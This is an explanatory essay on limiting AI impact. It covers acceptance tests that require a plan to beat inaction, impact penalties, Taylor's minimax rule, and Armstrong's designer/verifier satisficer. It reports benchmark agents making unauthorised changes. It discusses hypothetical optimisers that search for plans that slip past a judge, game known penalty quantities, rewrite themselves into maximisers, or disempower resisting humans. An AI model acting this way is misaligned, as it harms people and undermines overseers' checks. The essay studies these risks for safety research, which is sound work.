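# Requiring an AI's plan to beat doing nothing as a way to limit its impact

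## What does it mean to require a plan to beat doing nothing?

One proposed way to limit the damage a powerful AI system can do is to compare its plans with inaction. The AI makes a plan, and a judge of some kind estimates how things would go if the AI followed it and if the AI did nothing. The AI carries out the plan only if the judge expects it to turn out better than doing nothing. This rule, the beat-nothing test, is meant to stop plans that score well on the AI's stated goal but leave people worse off. Its supporters also hope it will discourage large changes to the world whose value is uncertain.

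The idea has no founding paper. Its parts come from the work of three AI safety researchers and from statistical research on how to replace one way of acting with another without making things worse. The AI safety work includes Stuart Armstrong's designs for low-impact agents, a decision rule by Jessica Taylor, and Alex Turner's work on whether an AI gets in people's way.

### The box and the vase

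An optimiser is a system that searches over plans and returns the one that scores highest on some objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, even if it works correctly. The objective has no term for the vase, so breaking it doesn't lower a plan's score, and the robot will break it for even a tiny advantage in moving the box. The designer could add a term for the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to foresee and penalise every disruption.

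Damage of this kind is a side effect, and the robot's stated goal, written u, is a proxy objective, meaning that it only partly matches what people want. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and describes four ways this can happen. First, if the proxy equals the goal plus random error, whoever picks the option with the highest proxy value tends to pick a large error too. Second, an extreme value may lie where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Third, acting on the proxy can itself destroy the relationship,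 as when someone relies on a wind-speed model to build so many windmills that they change the wind. Fourth, other people can game the measure, as in the possibly apocryphal story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

These problems get worse as optimisation gets stronger. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tested this on agents that learn from reward, in a wide range of environments. Optimising an imperfect proxy past a critical point often lowered performance on the true objective.

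Current AI agents have more ordinary side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change a model made against a list of the changes the user had authorised. For an inbox, at least, it is possible to list every permitted change. A model told to answer a customer's email about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. Much of that comes from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before acting; on clear requests the figure was 4.1%. The benchmark counts unauthorised changes whether or not they do harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies coding agents that cause harm while finishing a harmless task, which it calls "harmful success", and warns that the finished task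 may reassure users that all went well.

Nobody can list everything that a superhuman optimiser acting in the world must not damage, because it finds plans that people could neither find nor fully check. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that "filter spam" is compatible with shutting down the internet, and "cure this person's cancer" with killing her and destroying all the cells in her body. Designers can add exceptions, but the list has to grow as the AI's power grows. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong compared the situation to playing chess against the computer Deep Blue, where he could predict little except that he would lose. Designers likewise can't foresee the AI's plan, or therefore what it might damage.

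### Penalties and acceptance tests

If the vases are too many to name, the designer might object to change as such. Impact regularisation covers any method that makes an AI prefer plans that change the world less, usually by means of a penalty:

score(π) = u(π) − λ · d(π, ∅)

Here π is a plan and ∅ is the do-nothing baseline, the expected outcome if the AI takes no action. The term d measures how far the plan's outcome lies from that baseline, and λ sets how heavily the plan is penalized for each unit of distance. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that most proposals fit this form, though the baseline varies. They treat the penalty as a rough substitute for everything the designer left out of u. People have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so an AI that leaves most things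 unchanged will usually do little damage.

Armstrong and Levinstein write the same scheme as U = u − μR, with μ in the place of λ and R in the place of the distance. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To give that world a definite meaning, they send the start signal down a wire with a tiny chance of interruption. Call the signal's arrival X and its failure ¬X. The penalty R then compares the probable futures given X with the probable futures given ¬X. In one version, the designers describe each possible world w by a list V_w of millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest gap in probability for any such list:

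R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

They reason that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities. They also put an upper bound on u, so that no gain in the task can outweigh an unlimited penalty.

It is hard to choose μ safely. The obvious method is to start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because one small reduction might take the AI from doing nothing straight to dangerous behaviour. Some invented numbers for the room show how this could happen. The last column gives the score from a judge who values the moved box as u does but subtracts 50 points for the vase.

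| Plan | Task score u | Distance from ∅ | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (∅) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry the box round the vase | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Go straight through | 10 | 5 | −40 |

With a penalty, going round scores 9 − λ and going straight scores 10 − 5λ. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 0.25, stands still if λ is above 9, and goes round for the wide range in between. But if the detour is so slow that it earns only 1 point instead of 9, no value of λ makes the robot take it. The robot stands still if λ is above 2 and breaks the vase if λ is below 2.

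An acceptance test works differently. It leaves the optimiser's objective alone and applies a condition to the plan that comes out of the search:

carry out π only if J(π) > J(∅)

where J is the judge's score. There is no λ to tune and no distance to define. In the table, the test stops the straight route and allows the detour, whether the detour earns 9 points or 1. The price is that somebody must supply a judge of value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. The two safeguards also come apart over large changes that people would welcome. A plan to wipe out malaria would carry an enormous penalty, and would pass the test easily if the judge cared about human health. So the test puts no direct limit on the size of a change. If it limits impact at all, it does so through the way judges score large and uncertain changes.

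The penalty nonetheless involves an implicit comparison with inaction. One reader of Armstrong's 2012 post objected that an AI facing a huge penalty would exert huge power to minimise it, for example by spreading nanotechnology over the planet to cancel out its own stray effects. Another replied that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, then any plan the AI prefers to inaction has a penalty of at most 1. The designers therefore need a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty above 1, while giving some useful plans a penalty smaller than the gain in u they produce.

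### Why the optimiser's own goal cannot be the judge

The reply works because the optimiser can always choose to do nothing. For the same reason, requiring a plan to beat doing nothing adds no constraint when the judge scores plans by the optimiser's own objective, since the optimiser would already reject any plan that scored worse than inaction.

Let Π be the set of plans open to the AI, including ∅ (doing nothing), and let π* be the plan in Π with the highest value of u. Since ∅ is in Π, u(π*) ≥ u(∅), so π* never scores below doing nothing on u. If the two tie, the optimiser loses nothing by staying idle. The robot in the table passes the test with 10 points against 0, and the vase breaks just as it would have without the test.

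Small changes to the setup do not help. The result is the same if u is an expected score, as long as the judge shares the optimiser's predictions, or if the judge uses some other scale that rises whenever u rises. It is also the same if the optimiser already works under a penalty, because a judge who applies the same penalised score will approve whatever maximises it. A safety margin makes the problem worse. If the plan must beat inaction by 9.5 points of u, the straight route passes but the careful detour fails, so the margin rejects modest plans and allows the ones that raise u most.

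The test can therefore reject the optimiser's plan only if the judge differs from the optimiser. They may differ only in their predictions. A judge with the same u but better information might know that the floor is slippery and that the robot will drop the box. Such a judge catches mistaken predictions, but does not object to a plan that breaks a vase as the optimiser predicted. To catch a flaw in the goal, the judge must value something that u leaves out, as the judge in the table does.

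Even then, a bare veto can leave the task undone when an acceptable plan exists. If the optimiser proposes the straight route and the judge rejects it, the box stays where it was, even though the detour would have passed. Designers could have the optimiser search only among plans that pass, and it would then find the detour. But the optimiser would then be searching partly for ways to get past the judge.

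The literature contains several candidates for the judge.

- A set of utility functions, each a rule giving every outcome a number, higher for outcomes it ranks as better: in Jessica Taylor's *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai*, each function gives the status quo a zero, and a plan counts for as much as its worst score in the set.
- A second AI with partly opposed goals, which in Stuart Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015) can veto what the first AI wants to build.
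- A person who reads the plan and approves or refuses it, although, as Amodei and colleagues say of asking people in general, such checks may have to be infrequent.
- A statistical estimate of how the plan would do, set against a reference policy, a known way of behaving that need not be inaction.

### Armstrong's satisficers

Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, turned to reduced impact after giving up on a simpler remedy, the satisficer. In the standard sense, a satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If the threshold is nine paperclips, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough, and the agent has no reason to turn the planet into a factory. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that such an agent may not remain a satisficer. A world with a maximiser has at least as high an expected utility as the same world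 with a satisficer in its place. A satisficer that can rewrite itself can therefore reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser, which may be easier than working out a complicated strategy of its own. Readers objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that an agent for which staying put was always enough would never get anything done.

The 2012 post started from there in search of a direct measure of impact. It was based on the idea that if an AI has reduced impact, the world would not be very different without it. Several of the measures in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper appear in the post in rougher form, and Armstrong (2017) described the paper in *Paper on reduced impact ideas* as a write-up of the various ideas. Later authors usually date the paper to 2017.

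In 2015 Armstrong returned to satisficers with a criticism that is harder to escape because it does not depend on self-modification. A threshold specifies how much utility is enough but not how to get it, so many pathological plans qualify along with the sensible ones. A reader of *Defining a limited satisficer* pointed out that if the goal is ten paperclips, "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" both meet it, and the agent may take whichever it finds first. Another reader suggested ranking plans by effort and damage and taking the first that is good enough. To get the right light in a room, the agent would try the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. That would help, but the ranking is itself a measure of impact, which the threshold does not supply. Later non-maximising designs, such as the SatisfIA project's *aspiration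 based non maximizing ai agent designs*, have the agent steer the expected value of some variable to a target instead.

Armstrong wanted a satisficer in the intuitive sense, an agent that reaches its goal with the least effort and disturbs the outside world no more than it must. He wanted its existence to make little difference to the prospects of agents with other goals. It also should not effectively help an agent that maximises its own goal u, or effectively resist one that minimises u. If it could not reach its goal without messing up the outside world, it would leave the goal unmet.

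## Why would the test limit a plan's impact?

The test would limit a plan's impact only because designers don't know exactly what people want. A judge who did know would approve a plan to wipe out malaria, despite its large impact. Nobody can write down the right utility function, but designers may be able to write down a set of candidates that contains it or something close to it. If a plan has to beat inaction according to every candidate, one that changes a great deal has more ways to fail than one that only moves a box, because each change may count against it under at least one candidate.

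### Taylor's minimax rule

Jessica Taylor's minimax rule gives this argument an exact form. Let V be the set of candidate utility functions, Π the set of plans, and O everything the designers have told the AI about the world it is in. The AI chooses

π* = the plan π in Π that maximises [ min over v in V of E[v | O, π] ]

Before the AI applies the rule, the designers shift each function in V by a constant so that inaction has an expected score of 0. They can always do this because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how a function ranks outcomes.

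Doing nothing is one of the plans in Π, and it scores 0 under every v, so its worst score is 0. The AI picks the plan with the highest worst score, so the chosen plan's expected score must be at least 0 under every v in V. If V contains the right utility function, people can expect to be no worse off than if the AI had stayed idle. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to say how probable each candidate utility function is.

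In the room with the vase, suppose V contains the robot's own task score and a second score that subtracts 50 points from it for a broken vase. The straight route scores 10 and −40, the detour scores 9 and 9, and the rule picks the detour. Now suppose V also contains a third function, which takes 12 points off any noisy plan for the sake of someone asleep in the corner. The detour scores −3 on that function, which is worse than doing nothing, so the robot stands still. Adding functions to V can only shrink the set of acceptable plans. If V contains both a function and its exact opposite, no plan can beat doing nothing on both, because any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. Taylor also sketches a variant that adds a small weight on u, so that the AI still has a task to do.

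The guarantee covers only expected scores, so a plan can pass the test and still break the vase. For example, a plan that earns 9 points and has a 10% chance of breaking the vase passes because its expected score is 9 − 5 = 4.

The guarantee also depends on each function's zero point, not its units. Doubling every score in one function never changes whether a plan passes, though it can change which of the passing plans the AI prefers. When a reader worried that one badly calibrated function might crowd out the others, Taylor partly agreed, saying that if one function is much harder to raise above 0 than the rest, the AI will put its resources into that one. The same reader suggested that an AI with a mistaken function in V would have a reason to stop people from building a later AI without the mistake. Taylor answered that the status quo already includes people building the later AI. The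 first AI therefore can't leave the later one's goal worse off than inaction would, provided that goal is also in V.

### What the AI has to know

O matters more in the rule than it seems to. Suppose the AI thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In the first, a certain plan gives v₁ a gain of 10 and v₂ a loss of 4. In the second, v₁ loses 4 and v₂ gains 10. The expected gain for each function is (10 − 4)/2 = 3, so the plan passes. But people may know that they live in the first world, where v₂ loses 4. Taylor's condition is therefore that the AI must have all the information people have.

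Taylor found this worrying. People can't write down everything they remember. An AI with all the right observations might go wrong in the same way if it reasoned badly from them. The value of inaction depends on quantities that are very hard to calculate, such as the chance that people will later build a well-designed AI by themselves.

The rule does not have to leave the AI permanently unsure about what people want. Taylor gives an example with two candidate functions and three outcomes:

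| Outcome | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5 |
| x₃ | 3 | 3 |

Without more information, the AI picks the compromise x₃, whose worst score is 3. Suppose it will first make an observation that points to the right function 75% of the time. It can then adopt a policy of choosing x₁ if the observation points to v₁ and x₂ if it points to v₂. Whichever function is right, this policy has an expected score of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, which beats the compromise. With these payoffs, the policy is better whenever the observation is right more than 60% of the time. So a worst-case rule can still favour learning which function is right, again without any prior probabilities for v₁ and v₂.

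The two parts of the proposal conflict. The safety guarantee requires O to contain as much as possible, but whatever O already accounts for can't count as new evidence about v. So the more O contains, the less the AI can learn from later observations. Taylor saw no clear way to fix this without relaxing the guarantee.

### Why the zero belongs at inaction

Economics has an older, similar rule. Bewley (2002) proposed it in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that had circulated since 1986, to explain why people so often decline investments and insurance when they don't know the odds. Bewley's decision maker holds a set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. An "inertia assumption" then keeps the decision maker at the status quo unless they prefer some alternative to it. Bewley says this assumption does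 not follow from rationality, so a rational person may or may not satisfy it.

The uncertainty here is about probabilities and Taylor's is about values, but the comparison works the same way. It differs from ordinary pessimism, which Bewley discusses as a rival theory and which rates each option by its lowest expected value, then picks the option with the highest rating. Suppose someone holds a ticket worth 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 70%, and a friend offers a certain 4 in exchange. The pessimist values the ticket at 3 and swaps. Bewley's decision maker keeps it, because at a 70% chance of rain the ticket is worth 7, so the swap isn't better under every distribution. A decision maker who is merely cautious may therefore choose a change, while Bewley's stays with the status quo unless the change is better under each distribution separately.

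The same issue arises in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which describes a robot that treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. The robot therefore considers many candidate rewards, and it plans for the worst one in a sample. According to the paper's appendix, such a planner's choices depend on where the zero lies. If an option scores 0 under every candidate, the robot will choose it unless another option scores above 0 under all of them. Where the zero lies is usually an arbitrary result of how the designer encoded the world. One remedy in the appendix is to give the robot's starting state a score of 0, so that the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly.

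Requiring a plan to beat doing nothing is supposed to make a robot avoid things it has never seen and its designer never mentioned, such as lava. The drawback is that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason, as *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges.

### From the worst case to a penalty

So far the link between uncertainty and impact has been informal. A short derivation, offered here as an illustration, makes it exact for one simple choice of V. Suppose the designers believe that u is roughly right: on every outcome, the true utility differs from u by at most ε. Let V contain every function that fits this description. Write p_π(x) for the probability of outcome x under the plan and p_∅(x) for its probability under inaction. According to any particular v, the plan's gain over inaction is

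Σ [p_π(x) − p_∅(x)] · v(x)

The v that makes the plan look worst is easy to find. It scores every outcome that the plan makes more likely ε below u, and every outcome that the plan makes less likely ε above u. Putting this v into the sum gives

worst-case gain = (gain in u) − ε · Σ | p_π(x) − p_∅(x) |

The last sum is the total change in outcome probabilities. It is 0 if the plan changes nothing and 2 if the plan replaces every outcome that could have happened without it, because the old outcomes lose a total probability of 1 and the new ones gain 1.

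This is the penalty formula, with ε as the weight λ and the total change as the distance d. A designer who turned to an acceptance test to avoid choosing λ still has to choose it. But the number is now an estimate of how far u might be wrong about any outcome, which gives people a better basis for debating its value than simply lowering λ until the AI starts to act.

Suppose ε = 1 and inaction is certain to lead to an outcome with u = 0. Plan A moves 10% of the probability to an outcome with u = 5. Plan B moves all of it to an outcome with u = 1.5, and plan C moves all of it to an outcome with u = 5.

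| Plan | Gain in u | Total change | Worst-case gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | accept |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | reject |
| C | 5 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | accept |

An optimiser that used only u would choose B over A. The test passes A and rejects B, because u could be wrong by enough for B to be harmful. For example, the new outcome might really be worth 0.5 and the old one 1. The argument for the test is strongest in cases like this, where it rejects a sweeping change with a modest expected benefit but allows a small change with a smaller total benefit.

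The test requires more gain for more change, but it doesn't cap how much a plan can change. Plan C changes everything and still passes comfortably, and Taylor's rule would choose it over A. Because the total change never exceeds 2, the penalty never exceeds 2ε, and any plan that raises u by more than that will pass whatever it does to the world. This makes the bound on ε crucial for a superhuman optimiser, which excels at finding plans with very high u. The bound has to hold for the strangest outcomes the optimiser can reach, where a proxy is most likely to differ from the goal.

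A second weakness of this version of the penalty is that it measures how much probability moves between outcomes, but not how different those outcomes are. If an "outcome" is a complete description of the future, then carrying a box across a room makes practically every future differ from the one inaction would have brought, because it stirs the air, and boiling the oceans does too. Both plans have a total change of about 2, so the penalty becomes a flat 2ε for any action.

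The repair is to let the possible error vary with the outcome. If u may be wrong by ε(x) on outcome x, the same reasoning gives

worst-case gain = (gain in u) − Σ ε(x) · | p_π(x) − p_∅(x) |

Suppose ε(x) is 0.1 for outcomes close to ordinary life, including the one inaction leads to, and 10 for outcomes unlike anything people have seen. A plan certain to lead to a familiar outcome scored at 1 has a worst-case gain of 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the outcome is instead strange and scored at 5, the worst-case gain is 5 − 0.1 − 10 = −5.1. The test now rules out large changes of uncertain value. It does so because of the uncertainty, not the size of the change, so a world without malaria could count as familiar enough to pass. But the designers must say where u is unreliable, which takes them most of the way back to defining a measure of distance from the status quo.

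### Regularisers as hidden adversaries

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, has general results of this kind. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes an agent that acts step by step. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that if the agent knows how its actions affect the world and is unsure only of the reward, planning for the worst reward is equivalent to planning for the stated reward with a penalty on the policy, the agent's way of choosing actions. The set of rewards the agent considers possible determines the form of the penalty.

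That penalty depends on how the error in the reward is measured. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the true reward lies within some distance α of the stated one. The worst-case return then equals the return under the stated reward minus α times a measure of how heavily the agent concentrates on particular situations and actions. For most ways of measuring the distance, the agent does best to spread its behaviour out. But if α limits the error on each situation and action separately, as ε does above, the penalty is the same for every policy, so a cautious agent ranks its options exactly as one that ignores the error would.

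In the derivation, the same kind of error produced a penalty on change because a single utility function scored both the plan and inaction. If each is instead scored by the function that is worst for it, plan B gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and inaction gets 0 − 1 = −1, so B wins by 1.5, which is its lead in u. B can lose only when the same function scores both. Pessimism about each plan separately would therefore not have limited impact.

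One can also start from a penalty and work out which errors it guards against, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, do. They study regularisers that penalise an agent for departing from a reference policy, and show that maximising the penalised reward is the same as playing a game against an imaginary adversary who may alter the reward within limits. For the most common penalty, the KL divergence, the adversary's worst choice is to reduce the reward of action a by

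Δr(a) = (1/β) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes the action, π₀(a) is the probability under the reference policy, and 1/β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy takes some action one time in a hundred and the agent takes it every time, the adversary can take log 100, or about 4.6 points, off its reward when β = 1. The adversary also has a budget:

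Σ π₀(a) · exp( β · Δr(a) ) ≤ 1

Lowering the reward for one action therefore requires raising it for others. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the agent earns at least its penalised score under every altered reward within the budget.

If the reference policy never acts, π₀(a) is 0 for every action, the ratio is infinite, and no finite reward can make acting worthwhile. A penalty of this form therefore works only if the reference policy sometimes acts. The guarantee also sets only a minimum for the agent's own reward, and doesn't ensure that the agent beats the reference policy. Under the budget, the adversary can never lower the reference policy's average reward and may raise it, so an agent can stay above its minimum and still do worse than the reference policy would have done under the altered reward.

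These results explain why penalties on change can protect against a mistaken goal. They give weaker support to any particular penalty, because nearly every sensible penalty is the best response to some imaginary adversary. The case for a particular penalty depends on whether its adversary's powers resemble the mistakes that designers really make.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Designers certainly make the mistake of leaving out things that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this mistake in a model where the state of the world consists of L attributes, all of which a person values. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall. The robot's proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the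 robot keeps increasing the proxy towards its highest attainable value.

If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

The main theorem concerns how low a person's utility can fall when a robot optimises an incomplete proxy for it. The theorem assumes, loosely, that the person's utility and the limits on resources make the world either impossible or undesirable if it is pushed far enough in any direction. Diminishing returns to each attribute, under some further technical assumptions, are enough to meet this condition. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person down to that level or below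 it, so long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every method of optimisation, because it depends only on where the optimisation ends up. Conversely, without the condition, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy covers revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. In their plots, utility also ends up falling for every other pair of attributes.

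An example with numbers invented to fit the constraint shows how the safeguards compare. Revenue and quality each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 6.5, and all four have a minimum of 0.

| What the robot does | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Maximises the proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Maximises the proxy, omitted attributes fixed | 2.8 | 6.5 | 18.6 |
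| Follows Taylor's rule, one function per attribute | 1.4 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| Maximises total utility | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The third row reflects another of their results. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes at their starting levels, and the proxy values the rest correctly given those levels, then every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Their model thus gives a theoretical reason to limit side effects even when nobody can say how much harm they would do.

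A beat-nothing test can stand in for that restriction, depending on what the judge knows. A judge who knows the whole utility function rejects the proxy-maximising plan, because it scores 14.1 and doing nothing scores 15. If the judge has thought of diversity but forgotten well-being, doing nothing scores only 8.5 on the remaining three attributes, so the judge approves a plan that leaves people worse off. Taylor's rule with one function for each attribute rejects any plan that lowers any of them. It has the advantage that it can be applied without knowing how much diversity is worth in revenue, but V must include all four attributes. The rule also excludes the best state, because reaching it means giving up some diversity and well-being.

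Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the restriction to remain hard to impose robustly, since nobody has a list of the attributes to protect. Their model assumes that the robot can put whatever it takes from an omitted attribute towards the proxy, and that it keeps optimising indefinitely, so it does not show that every omission is disastrous. For example, a thermostat's objective omits almost everything people value, yet the thermostat does little harm.

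They also consider a person who watches the robot and can change its proxy or switch it off. If the person prepares for the worst, the best choice is to switch the robot off at once, since it might destroy an enormous amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score. They call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and go on to assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices an attribute left out of its proxy only when doing so raises its score. The person can then benefit from the robot by choosing the attributes that currently matter most as the proxy and revising that choice before the robot has moved far. Similarly, the only plan that passes a worst-case test is to do nothing, unless the designers are willing to rule out some of the ways a plan could go wrong.

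### Would capable search limit its own impact?

Some AI safety researchers have suggested that a capable planner might disturb less than expected even without a test, an idea they call "natural impact regularization". A planner usually breaks a large problem into subgoals, and a solution to one subgoal is useless if it ruins the others. For example, a cook who goes out to get cocoa for a cake has good reason not to break the eggs, because the cake needs them too. The planner also has reason to avoid large changes because they can lead to conditions where its predictions are poor.

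Competent planning probably does work this way, but the restraint protects what the planner still needs, and people may need other things. A cook who cares only about the cake no longer needs the oven once the cake is finished. A planner might even find it convenient to pave over its surroundings, because a simpler world is easier to predict. The researcher who raised the idea accepted that it would not guarantee safety, since the AI could still make any change that doesn't interfere with its own plans.

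## Could a second superhuman optimiser be the judge?

People may well be unable to follow a superhuman optimiser's plan, and then they can't check it. Another superhuman AI might be able to follow it, but would have no reason to reject a harmful plan unless the plan threatened something it values. In *Creating a satisficer* (March 2015), Armstrong proposed a way to give it such a reason, in which one AI designs an agent and a second AI with a partly opposed goal can veto the design.

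The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, had sponsored Armstrong to spend time alone thinking up ways to control AI. MIRI's *Recent AI control brainstorming by Stuart Armstrong* reports that he produced sixteen ideas of varying polish. Armstrong's index of them, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, lists the satisficer among the most important or developed, though he later noted that he had "big doubts about this approach".

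### The designer and the verifier

Write M(x) for an AI that maximises x, and S for the satisficer that people will actually use. The design works in four steps.

1. The designer AI, M(u − v), writes the code for S, which is the only thing it can do. Its goal is to make u high and some other quantity v low, but it doesn't yet know what u and v are. It knows only that u has an upper limit that is easy to approach.
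2. People add the task u to the code, which gives S(u).
3. The verifier, M(εu + v), receives the design along with the designer AI's whole reasoning. It knows what v is and prefers it high. It also puts a very small weight, ε, on u.
4. The verifier makes a single decision, which is whether people may build S(u).

The verifier makes this decision on the assumption that people will later release it into the world to pursue its own goal, though they need not do so. The *Forum digest* (2015) describes Armstrong's separate proposals for making an AI act as if a nearly impossible event were almost certain.

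The imagined release gives the verifier a reason to care how S behaves. It would veto an S that used up a continent's steel, because it would have less to work with later. If S made the world easier to take over, the verifier could later push v higher, so the designer AI, which prefers v low, would avoid writing such an S. S should therefore achieve u and leave v roughly where it would have been without S. Since v could be almost anything, Armstrong hoped this would limit impact in general.

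The upper limit on u matters because the verifier also values u a little. In an example Armstrong gave to a reader, u is 1 if the AI makes at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise. Suppose ε is 0.01 and S has a 99% chance of making a paperclip by ordinary means. Taking over a country's factories might raise that to 99.99%, but the verifier would value the improvement at only about 0.0001 and would veto the takeover if it reduced v by more than that. If u instead counted paperclips without limit, the verifier would value an S that made 10³⁰ of them at 10²⁸ and might let it through.

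### A test that blocks gains as well as losses

A reader of the post wrote out the two AIs' conditions. Let Δu and Δv be the changes that S makes to expected u and v, compared with not building it. The designer AI gains from S if Δu > Δv, and the verifier gains if εΔu > −Δv. Together these give

−εΔu < Δv < Δu

With Δu = 1 and ε = 0.01, v can fall by at most 0.01 but could rise by almost 1, so the conditions alone do not keep v from changing much. A designer AI that knew v would push it down to the lowest level the verifier allowed.

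The pressure against gains comes from the designer AI not knowing v. Armstrong preferred to make v and −v equally likely. Suppose S would fully achieve u but also raise some quantity by 0.4. If v is that quantity, the verifier allows S and the designer AI scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If v is the negative of that quantity, the verifier vetoes S and the designer AI scores 0. The average is 0.3, whereas an S without the side effect would score 1. The designer AI can be sure that S will pass in both cases only if the side effect is no larger than εΔu, which is 0.01 here.

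The reader had objected that v and −v would cancel out, so the designer AI's ignorance of v would give no protection. That would be true without a veto, because the side effect would earn the designer AI either 0.6 or 1.4, which averages 1, the same as no side effect. Armstrong answered that the verifier does know v. Its veto removes the cases where the shift would benefit the designer AI and leaves those where it hurts.

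The result is stricter than requiring a plan to beat doing nothing. Taylor's minimax rule allows a plan that makes things better under every utility function in its set. Armstrong's design discourages even improvements, so it requires plans to change little. The same reader imagined a mail robot that might skip one delivery to stop a blind pedestrian from walking in front of a truck, but would not do it for two pedestrians, because an agent that did so much unrequested good would have been vetoed. Armstrong replied that an arbitrary v is probably nasty, and so is −v, so people should not want S to push either of them far.

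That is a fair answer for arbitrary goals, but it means S can't do much good that nobody asked for. The reader suggested adding rescues to u. This would work for the rescues people think of, but the list of good things to add would be incomplete, like the list of vases not to break.

Another reader thought a simple penalty would do the same job. S would maximise

E[u] − (E[v] − v₀)²

where v₀ is the expected value of v if the AI does nothing. A gain of 0.4 and a loss of 0.4 both cost 0.16, and the sum can include penalties for many different v's. Armstrong's reason for keeping v secret applies to this rule as well. An AI that knows which quantities count could do as it liked with the world and then adjust those quantities until the expected change was zero.

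Armstrong and Levinstein later used a two-sided test as one of their measures of impact. It compares the future if the AI's start signal arrives (X) with the future if the signal fails (¬X), and does so for a large set of utility functions 𝒰:

R = max | E(u′ | K, X) − E(u′ | K, ¬X) |

The maximum runs over every u′ in 𝒰 and every selection K from a large set of facts about the world. Because of the absolute value, a plan that raises some u′ by 5 gets the same penalty as one that lowers it by 5.

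### Values and concepts the AI lacks

Taylor told Armstrong in the comments on his post that she doubted the design was safe. She understood it as an attempt to maximise u while barely changing the expected value of almost every v the designer AI thinks possible. If none of those v's is close to human values, S could destroy what people care about without changing the expected value of any of them. She thought the design might be usable if the designer AI's prior, the probabilities it starts with, already gave human values a non-negligible chance. That could be true if an AI that had observed people needed only a short further description to specify what they value.

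How large that chance must be depends on how the designer AI combines the possibilities. Suppose a careful S achieves 0.98 of u and never faces a veto. A reckless one achieves 0.99, but the verifier would veto it if v were human values, which has a one-in-a-thousand probability. Leaving aside the effects on v itself, the reckless S has an expected score of 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989, so the designer AI would choose it over the careful one.

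Armstrong's reply did not depend on human values being in the prior. To destroy those values on any large scale, S would have to destroy people or make them powerless. But people would resist an AI that tried to take over the world for some arbitrary v. Without that resistance, the verifier could expect to achieve more v after its release, so removing people would count as a change even if v had nothing to do with them.

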